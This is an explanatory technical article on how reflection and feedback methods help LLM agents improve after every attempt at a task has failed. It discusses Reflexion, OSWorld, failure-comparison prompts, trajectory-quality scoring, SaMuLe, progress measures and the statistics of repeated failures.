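# Diagnostic feedback for LLM agents when every attempt at a task has failed

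## What is diagnostic feedback, and what changes when no attempt succeeds?

A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text and generates more text. An agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment, such as a desktop, a website or a code base. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe the agent as a loop in which it takes in a partial view of the environment, updates its memory, reasons about what to do, and acts. The environment's response becomes input to the next round.

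Agents fail often, and developers have two broad ways to improve the next attempt. They can retrain the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or they can leave the weights alone and change its input. In the second approach, a model writes an account of what happened in the failed attempt and what to do differently, which researchers call a reflection. The agent receives this reflection as input when it tries again. Diagnostic feedback is a reflection that names the cause of the failure and what to change in response. "Your previous attempt did not succeed" is not diagnostic because it gives neither.

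It is easier to identify why an attempt failed when another attempt at the same task has succeeded. Most methods compare failed attempts with successful ones and draw lessons from the differences. In the all-failed case, every recorded attempt at the task has failed, so this comparison is impossible.

### A desktop task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks on real Ubuntu desktops, and much of the research on desktop agents uses it. In one task, a document is open in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, and the instruction is "Make Times New Roman the default Font".

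An attempt is one run of the agent at the task. It takes place on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the benchmark software restores to a saved state so that every attempt starts from the same screen. At each step the agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the visible buttons and menus. It responds with a line of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. It can also wait, declare the task done, or declare the task infeasible. The attempt ends when the agent makes either declaration or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments and 100 in many later ones. The trajectory is the record of the attempt's observations and actions, along with the agent's reasoning if it was saved.

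A grader, which is a program or model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. In OSWorld, the researchers wrote a grading script for each task that inspects the state in which the agent left the machine. For the font task, the script checks an entry in LibreOffice's settings file. Xie and colleagues allow fractional scores for some partly achieved goals, but many studies use only a binary reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

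*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this task by GPT-5 inside Agent S3, a framework that lets the model choose at each step whether to use the mouse and keyboard or write code. The agent opened the styles panel and changed the default paragraph style to Times New Roman. That is a sensible reading of the instruction, but the change affects only the open document, and the attempt scored 0.

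The agent could not tell from a score of zero that the problem was the word "default". A second language model, playing the user, then wrote feedback saying that the change affected only one file and that the program-wide font was still the old one. The agent went to Tools, then Options, then Basic Fonts, set the font there and passed on its first retry, after 32 steps in all. This was good diagnostic feedback, but the simulated user had information about the result that the grader expected. An agent that has to diagnose its own failure usually has only the trajectory and the score of zero.

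### The Reflexion loop

The standard procedure for self-written feedback goes back to Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. They divide the work among three roles, all of which a language model can fill, and a memory:

1. The Actor makes attempt number *t* and leaves a trajectory.
2. The Evaluator reads the trajectory and returns a score.
3. If the score signals failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes a short text on what went wrong and what to try next.
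4. The program adds this text to the memory and drops the oldest entry when the memory is full. Shinn and colleagues usually kept between one and three reflections, because the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once.
5. The environment resets, and the Actor tries again with the memory in its prompt.

The loop runs until the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the experimenter stops it. The agent learns only through a few paragraphs of stored text, and the model's weights never change.

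In one example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, the agent was told to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug to desk 2, where there was no lamp, and twice tried to use the lamp there. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed. In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The next attempt succeeded within a few steps.

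On the successful second attempt, the agent again picked up the mug before using the lamp, so the order that the model had criticised was harmless. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location. A reflection can contain both a doubtful diagnosis and a useful fact, and a later success does not show which of them helped.

Shinn and colleagues ran the loop on 134 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-3 and completed 130 of them over twelve rounds, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. On 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining information from several Wikipedia articles, the accuracy of GPT-4 with a search tool rose from 39% to 51%. The version without reflections could also retry, but it solved none of the questions it had missed the first time. Another HotPotQA test checked whether the written explanation mattered, and reflections raised accuracy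 by 8 percentage points more than simply showing the agent its most recent trajectory.

The same paper reports two failures. With starchat-beta, a small open model, accuracy on Python problems was 26% both with and without the loop. On WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find a product that fits a customer's request, the researchers stopped after four rounds because they saw no improvement and the reflections did not help. They attribute this to WebShop requiring more varied search behaviour than the agent produced. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent of late 2026 would perform, but the procedure is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) describes an agent with the same parts and a memory of at most three reflections, except that its Evaluator gives a score after every action.

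Reflexion's loop stops at the first success, so every reflection in its memory comes from a failed attempt. It has therefore been a method for the all-failed case from the beginning, though it looks at one attempt at a time. It also used information from outside those attempts. The ALFWorld agent started with two worked examples from the same kind of household, and on HotPotQA the Evaluator compared each answer with the true one.

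### Three situations that call for different feedback

Newer methods often run several attempts first and analyse them together. What the analysis can show depends on how the attempts turned out. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to make GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 more reliable on OSWorld. After each round of attempts, a model read the trajectories and wrote advice for the next round. The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each of three situations and gave no feedback when every attempt had succeeded.

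| Situation | What the analysing model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed outcomes | Successful and failed attempts from the current round | Things to do, things to avoid, and a step-by-step plan taken from the successful attempts |
| Earlier success on file | Failed attempts from the current round and a successful one from an earlier round | Things to do, things to avoid, and a step-by-step plan taken from the earlier success |
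| Failures only | Failed attempts and nothing else | Things to do and things to avoid |

In all three, the model sees the agent's reasoning and descriptions of what changed on the screen at each step. The researchers also give it the true outcome of every attempt, so that errors in judging success don't affect the experiment. Only the last row lacks a plan. When there are only failures, the researchers ask the model to build on whichever attempt looks most promising.

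A successful attempt provides two things that this advice must be written without. The first is a point of divergence, the step where a good run and a bad run begin to differ. If both runs start from the same screen and share their first twelve steps, those steps cannot have doomed the bad run, because the good run took them too and succeeded. The fault lies at step thirteen or later, and the point of divergence is the natural place to look. In the font task, the difference between a run that went to Tools and Options and one that went to the styles panel would be obvious.

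Now suppose that three attempts all changed the paragraph style and all scored zero. They also all opened a menu, typed the font's name and pressed OK. Any of these steps could be the fault, as could something that none of the attempts did, such as saving the file. John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" needs one case in which the effect occurs and one in which it does not. When every attempt fails, we can only look for what the attempts have in common, and they can share harmless steps as well as harmful ones. Numerical training has a related problem, because methods that score each attempt against the others at the same task have no differences to use when every score is zero.

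When every attempt has failed, the agent also lacks a plan that is known to work. An agent can repeat a successful plan without understanding why it works. If a past run reached the right dialogue box through Tools and Options, the next run can do the same, and a wrong theory about fonts does no harm. Advice drawn from failures, such as "Try the global options", may be right, but it is only a hypothesis until the next attempt tests it on this task.

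A successful run is an imperfect guide. Two runs can differ in many ways unrelated to the outcome, and a plan that worked once may have worked by luck. The experiment also does not show how much worse the failures-only advice performed, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report only combined results for all tasks, with no separate figure for that prompt.

### How often does every attempt fail?

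The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. The remaining tasks are the all-failed case. (A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all *k* attempts.)

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put pass@10 on OSWorld at about 78% for GPT-5 in Agent S3. The agent succeeded in all ten attempts on about 36% of the tasks. So about 42% had mixed outcomes and about 22% had no success in ten attempts, or roughly 80 of the 361 tasks used. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share of mixed outcomes, with 159 of the 361 tasks (44%) having at least one success and at least one failure in ten GPT-5 attempts.

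How much should one conclude from ten failures? Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that *k* of them all fail is

(1 − p)^k.

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.1, all k = 8 independent attempts will fail with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on *p* after *k* straight failures. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would occur only 5% of the time. For ten failures, setting (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so ten straight failures do not rule out an agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts.

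| Failures in a row (k) | Chance of such a run if p = 0.1 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Lowering the bound to one in twenty takes 59 failures. In 2025 experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, one GPT-5 attempt cost 72 cents and took about 15 minutes on average, so 59 attempts at a single task would cost about $42 and take more than 14 hours of machine time. Few studies run nearly that many attempts per task.

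A bound describes the worst case, and a typical value is lower. If we start by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, then after ten failures the eleventh attempt has a 1/12 chance of succeeding, or about 8%. Even so, when an agent fails ten times, reads some feedback and then passes, the feedback may not have contributed.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each starts from a fresh virtual machine. The assumption doesn't hold if the attempts share an email account or a shopping cart, since one run can then disturb the next. It also stops holding as soon as the agent reads a reflection, because the feedback is meant to change *p*.

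Ten failures on one task therefore leave *p* very uncertain, but results across a whole benchmark are more informative. The 2025 paper gives a pass@4 of 74.7% for GPT-5, so about 25% of tasks had no success in four attempts. If *p* had been 0.1 on each of those tasks, six more attempts should have left 0.9^6, or 53%, of them unsolved, which is about 13% of the benchmark. The actual figure after ten attempts was about 22%. The comparison is rough because it combines rounded numbers from two papers, but it suggests that GPT-5's chance on most of these tasks was far below one in ten, and that more attempts of the same kind would have solved few of them.

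One attempt each by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 together solved 80.5% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5 alone solved in ten attempts. So other models could solve at least some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

The best agents now do much better on OSWorld. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, which is higher than GPT-5's score with ten tries on the earlier version. Cases where every attempt fails now occur on harder tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from June, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of them. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists a later result of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, on a version with modified tasks and grading.

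These success rates don't show how many tasks went entirely unsolved, but such tasks exist for recent models too. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software in six languages, three tasks from one group have a score of 0.00 in every language for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Another task has a score of 0.10 in all twelve combinations of model and language. A single obstacle that stops both models at the same point seems a more likely explanation for these identical scores than bad luck.

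### What a run of failures can mean

Four explanations fit a column of zeros, and they call for different responses.

The failures may be bad luck, in which case the agent's approach works some of the time and the sensible response is to run it again. Feedback may even do harm here if it leads the agent to abandon a method that was fine.

The agent may be able to do the task but keep choosing the wrong strategy, as GPT-5 did with the paragraph style. Diagnostic feedback exists to fix correctable strategies like this one, and one accurate sentence can be enough.

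The agent may also lack the ability to do the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, broke 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and measured how often each action moved a subgoal forward. For clicks, the rate was 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.0% for the open model MiniMax M3, which the researchers saw try to close a window and miss the close button. Advice to click the close button would not help an agent that is already trying to. Ability can also vary by operating system. *OS-Omni* (November 2026) finds that the three leading models exceed the human success rate on Linux, but the best of them is 33.5 points below it on iOS. An agent that repeatedly fails an iPhone task may need a better model or a different tool, which written feedback can't provide.

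Finally, the task or the grader may be at fault. One OSWorld instruction asks for the addresses of five self-service visa machines in a district of Shenzhen, but the grading script only accepts a document with exactly three. The agent roughly followed the instruction in three attempts and scored zero each time. After the researchers rewrote the instruction to match the script, it succeeded in all three attempts. A model that trusted the original zeros would have looked for a mistake in the agent's work.

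These explanations overlap. The font failure could count as a wrong strategy or as a vague instruction, depending on how much one thinks a user should have to spell out. OSWorld also includes tasks that are infeasible by design, where the agent scores only by declaring that the task cannot be done. An agent that keeps trying such a task will score zero every time. Although the task is impossible, the failure is one of strategy, because the agent should have stopped and declared the task infeasible.

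### What evidence is left

An analyst without a successful attempt has to use weaker evidence to choose among the explanations, starting with the observations. Screenshots show whether a click landed or a window opened, but they do not show everything. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that feedback worked poorly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model tends to work through code, which changes files without a visible effect on the screen.

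Error messages can fill that gap. When Agent S3 runs code, it receives the program's output and exit status, which often locate a fault much more precisely than a screenshot does. Shinn and colleagues tested such signals with GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%, and adding tests it had written itself, without reflections, did not change that. Reflections without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the model could not tell when its program was already correct and went on to damage it. Tests and reflections together raised it to 68%. The sample is small and the model is old, but reflection without an outside signal did make results worse, and an analyst who has only failures is always closer to that situation than one who has a success to examine.

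The next resource is partial progress, which a binary reward hides. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both receive zero. Finer scoring shows the difference. *OSWorld 2.0* uses about 27 checkpoints per task, and by that measure Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Many of its failures therefore contain a good deal of correct work.

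Where no checkpoints exist, a model can judge progress from the trajectory, but the results are uneven. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, against 95.6% for human reviewers. On whether a subgoal was feasible, it scored 61.9 and the humans 91.6, on a scale that weights feasible and infeasible cases equally. It was too optimistic, calling 5.1% of subgoals infeasible where the human annotators found 15.3%, and more reasoning made this worse. When every attempt has failed, a judge that mistakes impossible steps for possible ones will recommend another try when the right advice is to give up or repair the task.

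Sometimes an outsider can supply a reference solution, which is a correct answer or valid plan that the agent did not produce. This restores much of what was missing, as the simulated user did in the font task. But the agent is then no longer working from its failures alone, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can diagnose itself.

The remaining source of information is what the model learned in training. A model trained on manuals and forum posts about LibreOffice may well have learned that the program has a global font setting, so its feedback can suggest that setting even if none of the failed attempts opened it. This knowledge is hard to rely on, because the model that writes the feedback is often the one that made the mistake. If it interpreted "default" as applying only to the open document during the attempt, it may do the same when diagnosing the failure and look for the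 fault in how it set the paragraph style.

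## How are several failed attempts compared with one another?

Comparative failure analysis examines several failed attempts together to find the errors they share and the attempt that got furthest. A model that reads only one failed attempt may repeat the misreading that caused the failure. Several attempts give it more evidence, because they can differ in useful ways even when all of them score zero. For example, one may have opened the right menu and run out of steps, while another nearly finished and then overwrote its own work.

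### Reading all the failures together

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published the full prompt that they use when a desktop agent has no success on file. It takes the analysing model through three sets of questions:

1. Which attempt made the most progress before failing, what different approaches did the agent try, and which errors recur?
2. Do the failures come from misunderstanding, poor execution or the environment, and which abilities seem to be missing?
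3. What should the next attempts do first, which basic approaches might work, and which errors should the agent avoid?

The model writes out its analysis and then its lists of things to do and to avoid, with at most ten items in each.

The question about different approaches may be the most useful. If three attempts at the font task all used the styles panel, asking which got furthest reveals little, but listing the approaches shows that the agent has tried only one. Comparison also works better when the attempts vary. If one attempt used the styles panel, another edited the text directly and a third wrote a script, it is easy to notice that all three changed only the open document, because they have little else in common.

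The failures-only prompt contains no request for a step-by-step plan. Without a successful attempt to copy, a model would have to invent a plan or reuse a sequence of steps that had failed. One wrong step in a plan can make every later step useless, because each step depends on the ones before it, whereas an agent can ignore a wrong item in a list of advice and still use the rest.

Another experiment in the same paper roughly measures how much an untested plan helps. The researchers had three small open models each write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then told the agent to follow that plan in every run. With random variation in the models' output switched off, adding the fixed plan raised the average success rate from 29.3% to 31.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 25.9% to 26.2% for OpenCUA, but lowered it from 29.0% to 26.4% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These results give no reason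 to expect much from a plan that has never worked, although the models are weak and wrote their plans before seeing any failure, so a plan based on failures might do better.

The prompt for mixed outcomes labels every score above zero a success, so on a task with fractional credit, a partly finished attempt could become the source of a plan. The failures-only prompt, unlike the mixed-outcome prompt, has no place for earlier feedback. A model analysing a second round of failures may therefore have no information about the advice the agent was following, unless the agent mentions it in its reasoning.

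### Choosing the least bad and the worst failure

The desktop prompt leaves it to a model to decide which attempt was most promising. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, published in October, calculate this instead. In their method, TQG-Exp, the agent attempts each training task eight times, four times with lessons stored from earlier tasks and four times without. A program then gives every trajectory a "trajectory quality loss", where lower is better:

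L = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ)

Here *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. PQ, the process quality, is a number above 0 and at most 1:

PQ = exp(−length − invalid − loops − early error)

Each of the four penalties lies between 0 and 1:

- Length is 0 for attempts no longer than the average at that task and rises to 1 for the longest.
- Invalid is the share of actions that the environment does not accept.
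- Loops is roughly the share of actions that repeat the block just before them, as in "go north, go south, go north, go south".
- Early error is 1 − t/T, where *t* is the step of the first error and *T* is the number of steps. It is 0 if there is no error. Invalid actions, repeated actions and actions after which nothing happens all count as errors.

Suppose three failed attempts have PQ values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which give losses of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. The reflecting model receives only the first attempt, which has the lowest loss, and the third, which has the highest. When every attempt fails, *y* is 0 for all of them, so the first term adds 1 to every loss and the ranking depends entirely on the four penalties.

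The method uses this failures-only comparison when all eight attempts fail. It compares two trajectories from the four attempts made without stored lessons, because Zhang and colleagues want to see which mistakes the agent makes unaided. The reflecting model writes one to three lessons, ordered by the stage of the task at which they apply. Its instructions forbid it to describe failed actions as successful or to invent a winning sequence that the trajectories do not support. If the failures support no reliable lesson, it should return an empty list. The desktop prompt allows shorter lists but doesn't explicitly allow an empty one.

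The instructions also account for the missing point of divergence. If at least one attempt succeeded, the model has to identify the earliest critical mistake. When every attempt failed, it should prefer an early mistake if the evidence supports one, but it should not insist on an early cause if the trouble appears only later.

PQ may measure only how tidy an attempt is, rather than how much progress it makes. Zhang and colleagues describe the position of the first error as a sign of progress before failure, but none of the four penalties refers to the task's goal. Suppose every attempt at the ALFWorld household task "heat some mug and put it in coffeemachine" runs to the study's limit of 30 steps. The length penalty is then 0 for all of them.

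In attempt A, the agent opens one cabinet and drawer after another and never finds a mug. Every action is valid and none repeats, so PQ is 1 and the loss is 1.0, the best possible for a failure. In attempt B, the agent types one invalid command at step 3, corrects it, finds the mug and heats it, then spends its last ten steps opening and closing the microwave with the hot mug in hand. The invalid command adds 1/30, or 0.03, to the penalty, and because it came as early as step 3, it adds another 1 − 3/30, or 0.9. Eight of the last ten actions count as repeats, which adds 8/29, or 0.28. The total penalty is 1.21, so PQ is exp(−1.21), or about 0.30, and the loss is 1.70.

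Attempt B only had to put the mug in the coffee machine to finish, yet the formula ranks it far below an attempt that never found a mug. These attempts are invented, but the penalties follow the published definitions. PQ measures tidiness, so it tracks progress only where untidy attempts also get stuck. That may often be true in text-based games, where a rejected command can mean that the agent has lost track of its location. Zhang and colleagues do not compare PQ with the number of subgoals that failed attempts reached. In the font task, an attempt that went cleanly through the styles panel could receive a perfect PQ.

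The choice of trajectories also affects what the reflecting model is likely to learn. If one failed attempt contains loops and another doesn't, the loops may be the most visible difference, and the model may conclude that the agent should avoid repeating actions. But the attempt without loops also failed, so removing them would not have been enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole system on ALFWorld, the shopping benchmark WebShop, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments in text. The table shows average success rates across these benchmarks. MemRL, the strongest competitor, stores whole trajectories and learns which are useful.

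| Model | No stored lessons | MemRL | TQG-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.20% | 80.83% | 85.33% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.27% | 76.41% | 84.96% |

The gains are large, but they provide little evidence about the failures-only comparison. The test tasks differ from the 100 training tasks in each benchmark, and during testing the agent also reads one or two successful trajectories from similar tasks. The researchers do not report how often all eight attempts failed, and no ablation (a test that removes one component) isolates the failures-only branch.

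The closest ablation replaces the quality loss with 1 − y, under which all failures tie. Both versions ran without the successful example trajectories. On ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, the success rate fell from 91.43% to 78.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 88.10% to 76.90% for Qwen3.5-Flash. But the replacement also changes how the system values stored lessons, and therefore which ones it retrieves. With retrieval by text similarity alone, the DeepSeek model's success rate recovered to 84.76%. Nearly half of its drop therefore came from poor retrieval rather than a worse choice of failures to study.

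### Sorting errors by type

The desktop prompt and TQG-Exp both pick out one attempt as the best of the failures. Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *SAMULE*, sort the errors instead and do not rank the attempts. Their method, usually written SaMuLe, dates from September 2025. It produces a set of reflections from training tasks and then trains a small model to write similar ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produces the reflections at three levels:

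1. One attempt. The agent tries a training task up to four times. After each failure, the model compares the trajectory with a reference solution, diagnoses the failure and writes a short high-level plan for the next attempt. The researchers tell it not to mention the reference solution in the diagnosis.
2. All attempts at one task. The model reads the attempts together and adds any new kinds of error to a growing list. It then goes through each trajectory, labels the faulty steps with error types and gives a reason for each label.
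3. One error type across tasks. The model reads faulty steps from different tasks that carry the same label, and writes a general explanation and a remedy.

The model then merges the material from all three levels into one reflection for each trajectory. Ge and colleagues use the trajectories and their reflections to train Qwen 2.5 3B, a much smaller model, to write the merged reflection from only the task and the trajectory. At test time, the smaller model needs no reference solution and reads only one attempt at a time, so it has to rely on what it learned from comparisons between attempts during training.

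The main test was TravelPlanner, in which the agent plans a trip that must satisfy a budget and many smaller rules. The error list for this benchmark has 26 types, including exceeding the budget and ignoring a minimum stay. Some look like duplicates, such as "Travel Time Scheduling Error" and "Travel Time Planning Error", although the researchers had told the model to merge similar types.

In one example, the agent's plan cost $2,064 against a budget of $1,900 and included one night in an apartment with a two-night minimum. The trained model identified both errors. A model trained with a variant of Retroformer, an earlier method that rewards reflections for improving the next attempt, attributed the failure to the locations and the meal times, although the plan included no meal times.

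The agent had at most four attempts at each query. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the pass rates were:

| Method | What guides the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No reflections | 4.44% |
| Reflexion | Reflections on single attempts | 5.56% |
| ExpeL | Lessons from successes and from success–failure pairs | 0.00% |
| Error-type lessons only | The third level of SaMuLe, without a trained model | 9.44% |
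| Retroformer variant | A trained reflection model | 12.78% |
| SaMuLe | A model trained on all three levels | 20.00% |

ExpeL's score of zero is the clearest evidence that a method relying on successes does badly when there are hardly any. Its lessons for TravelPlanner were mostly about cost and omitted the rules on accommodation and travel time, so the agent did worse than with no lessons. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed 9.44% of the queries without reflections, ExpeL reached 17.22%, slightly above Reflexion's 16.67% but well below SaMuLe's 29.44%.

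SaMuLe's lead over Reflexion was proportionally smaller where success was more common. On the NATURAL PLAN benchmark, SaMuLe scored 60.31% to Reflexion's 50.00% in trip planning and 48.50% to 40.50% in meeting planning. In the customer-service simulation Tau-bench, it scored 87.83% to 82.61% on retail tasks and 66.00% to 56.00% on airline tasks.

Ge and colleagues also tested a version of SaMuLe for conversations that the agent cannot restart. The agent predicts each user reply before it arrives, and reflects when the actual reply differs significantly. This version scored 75.97% on retail tasks and 55.32% on airline tasks, compared with 69.75% and 48.50% for Reflexion.

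SaMuLe's reference solution is the part that least suits the all-failed case, since an agent that has never succeeded may not have one. The researchers therefore varied its use on TravelPlanner. The pass rate was 18.33% without a reference solution, 20.00% with one at the first level only, and 15.56% with one at the first two levels. Ge and colleagues suggest that the reference helps when the model checks a single attempt item by item. But a trip can have many valid plans, and a model that keeps seeing one of them may treat every departure from it as an error and miss real errors.

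That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. TravelPlanner's validation set has 180 queries, so these rates correspond to 33, 36 and 28 solved queries. A single rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the order. The gap between the version without a reference (33 queries) and Reflexion (10) is less likely to be due to chance. SaMuLe therefore keeps most of its advantage without a reference solution. However, the comparison does not test learning from failures alone, because the second level includes successful attempts wherever the agent produced any.

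Ge and colleagues also checked whether the reflections removed the errors they described. They gave the agent the merged reflections, reran the tasks and relabelled the errors. On TravelPlanner, the reduction in errors was 0.67 for SaMuLe and 0.13 for Reflexion. SaMuLe had an advantage in this comparison because its merged reflections drew on a reference solution for the same task, while Reflexion's reflections did not.

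### Measuring how far an attempt got

To say which attempt got furthest, an analyst needs a measure of progress, usually the share of subgoals completed. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a study of tasks on simulated websites, calculates this after every step. If a task has *m* subgoals, progress after step *t* is

P(t) = (subgoals verified after step t) / m.

A subgoal counts as achieved only if the recorded change in the environment supports it. The agent's notes can help locate the evidence but do not count as evidence. Progress can also decrease, for instance when the agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves a page that was in the right state.

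An attempt's highest and final scores can therefore differ, and the gap affects the advice for the next attempt. Suppose a task has four subgoals, and an attempt completes three by step 9 and then undoes two. Its score peaks at 0.75 and ends at 0.25. The next attempt should probably keep the first nine steps and change what follows. Another attempt might also end at 0.25 without ever scoring higher, and there would be no reason to keep as much of it.

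Equal weights can mislead when subgoals differ in importance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives each subtask a weight and adds up the weights of those completed, so a finished task scores 1. The score can still mislead if the weights are wrong. If an agent completes eight routine subtasks out of ten but all the difficulty is in the other two, a score of 0.8 makes the attempt look much closer to success than it was.

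Writing a checking script for every subgoal takes work, and some researchers use a model instead. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), people describe subgoals, such as enabling Wi-Fi, in short notes. A model judges each subgoal several times, and the majority verdict is used. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging multi-agent systems, has a model mark each milestone as achieved, partial or missed and cite evidence from the log. A milestone is partial if, for example, the agent found the right document but did not extract the required quotation.

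These measures depend on correct subgoals. If a model misreads the font task and lists its subgoals as opening the styles panel, choosing Times New Roman and confirming, the failed attempt has completed every subgoal. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a similar error on WebShop, in which an agent misunderstood a key product attribute, estimated its progress too confidently and bought the wrong item. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents' own progress reports can also change while actual progress stays the same.

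Estimates of progress also improve when the model can see an attempt with the opposite outcome, but no such attempt exists when every attempt has failed. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct estimated what share of the subtasks each WebShop attempt had completed. Its estimates were closer to GPT-4o's when it compared a failure with a success than when it read one attempt alone. GPT-4o also found invented content in 8.8% of the lessons Qwen drew from single failed attempts, compared with 3.8% of those it drew from paired attempts. Because GPT-4o was the standard in both tests, the results measure agreement with another model rather than accuracy.

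On some tasks, even a good measure of progress would not help much. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes robot tasks, such as attaching a camera to a tripod, that give no credit for a part that is almost attached. The researchers gave a monitoring model notes on earlier failures so that it could guide recovery. The score was 0 on all eight instances tested, with or without the notes. A finer score could have shown which attempts came close, but after each recovery, control returned to a policy that could not do the precise final movement.

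### Asking what a failed attempt did achieve

Another way to use a failed attempt is to find a different goal that it did meet. *AgentHER* (2026) adapts this idea from hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that treats the outcome an agent reached as if it had been the goal. A model reads the failed trajectory and writes a new instruction to fit it. The observations must support every factual claim in that instruction, and two independent judge models must each be sufficiently confident that the trajectory fulfils it. The method uses the trajectories that pass as training examples and discards the rest.

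*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) describes a method called ECHO, in which the model also names goals that the agent did not reach but could have reached with what the trajectory reveals. For example, if an agent looking for a mug passed a book, the trajectory shows how to fetch the book. ECHO writes an improved route to each goal and stores it as text. Because the model constructs these routes itself, some may not work when the agent tries them. According to the paper, a very short description stored early can also make later trajectories ineffective.

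Relabelling mainly produces material for other tasks, but it can also help to diagnose the original failure. The font attempt made Times New Roman the default in the open document, and comparing this result with the original instruction can show that the mistake lies in the limit "in the open document". If the model misreads the instruction as the agent did, however, it may overlook that limit and judge that the attempt fulfilled the instruction. The score of zero would then be the only sign that the attempt had failed.

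### Is the attempt that got furthest the best one to build on?

The failures-only desktop prompt is based on the assumption that the most promising failure is a good base for the next attempt. This makes sense when the error is small and comes late, because starting over would throw away correct work. *AOI* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, found that failed attempts often contained the right idea but made an error in carrying it out, such as using a wrong command option or resource name. A model trained to repair these attempts raised the average grade a judge model gave them from 7.18 to 8.27.

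In Sokoban, the same assumption can lead to a dead end. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used six-by-six boards with two boxes. Suppose in attempt A the agent clears a path by pushing the first box into an unmarked corner, where it is stuck, and then pushes the second box onto its target. Half the boxes are in place. In attempt B, the agent runs out of moves with neither box on a target, but it could still have moved both there.

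B is the better attempt to build on, even though A scores 0.5 and B scores 0 by the usual count. An agent that copies A up to its best point also copies the push into the corner, and no later move can save the attempt. The next attempt starts with a fresh board, so A's mistake can affect it only through advice to build on A.

The same problem arises in the font task, where no step is irreversible. An attempt that sets the font in the styles panel looks nearly finished, while one that opens the program-wide options and runs out of steps looks far behind, even though it was using the right method. If the agent were advised to build on the styles-panel attempt, it would be refining a method that cannot succeed.

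Research on program repair offers some indirect evidence, because tests make partial progress easy to count. Earlier methods chose which faulty program to revise next based on the share of tests it passed and how often the system had already revised it. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) points out that this share does not show why a program fails or how hard it will be to fix. A program that fails every test because of one missing import may need a single edit, while one that passes nine tests out of ten may need a new algorithm. Using a model trained to choose among proposed repairs, the study found fixes with 21% fewer revisions than the best competing method. This moderate saving suggests that the share of tests passed is a usable guide but not the best one.

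Similar problems arise in searches for better prompts or agents. *GEPA* (2025), a method for improving prompts, doesn't always build on the highest-scoring prompt, because that often traps the search at a solution that small changes can't improve. It keeps every prompt that is best on at least one task, unless another prompt dominates it, and favours those that lead on more tasks. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), in which coding agents modify their own code, gives every earlier agent some chance of becoming the starting point for a new version.

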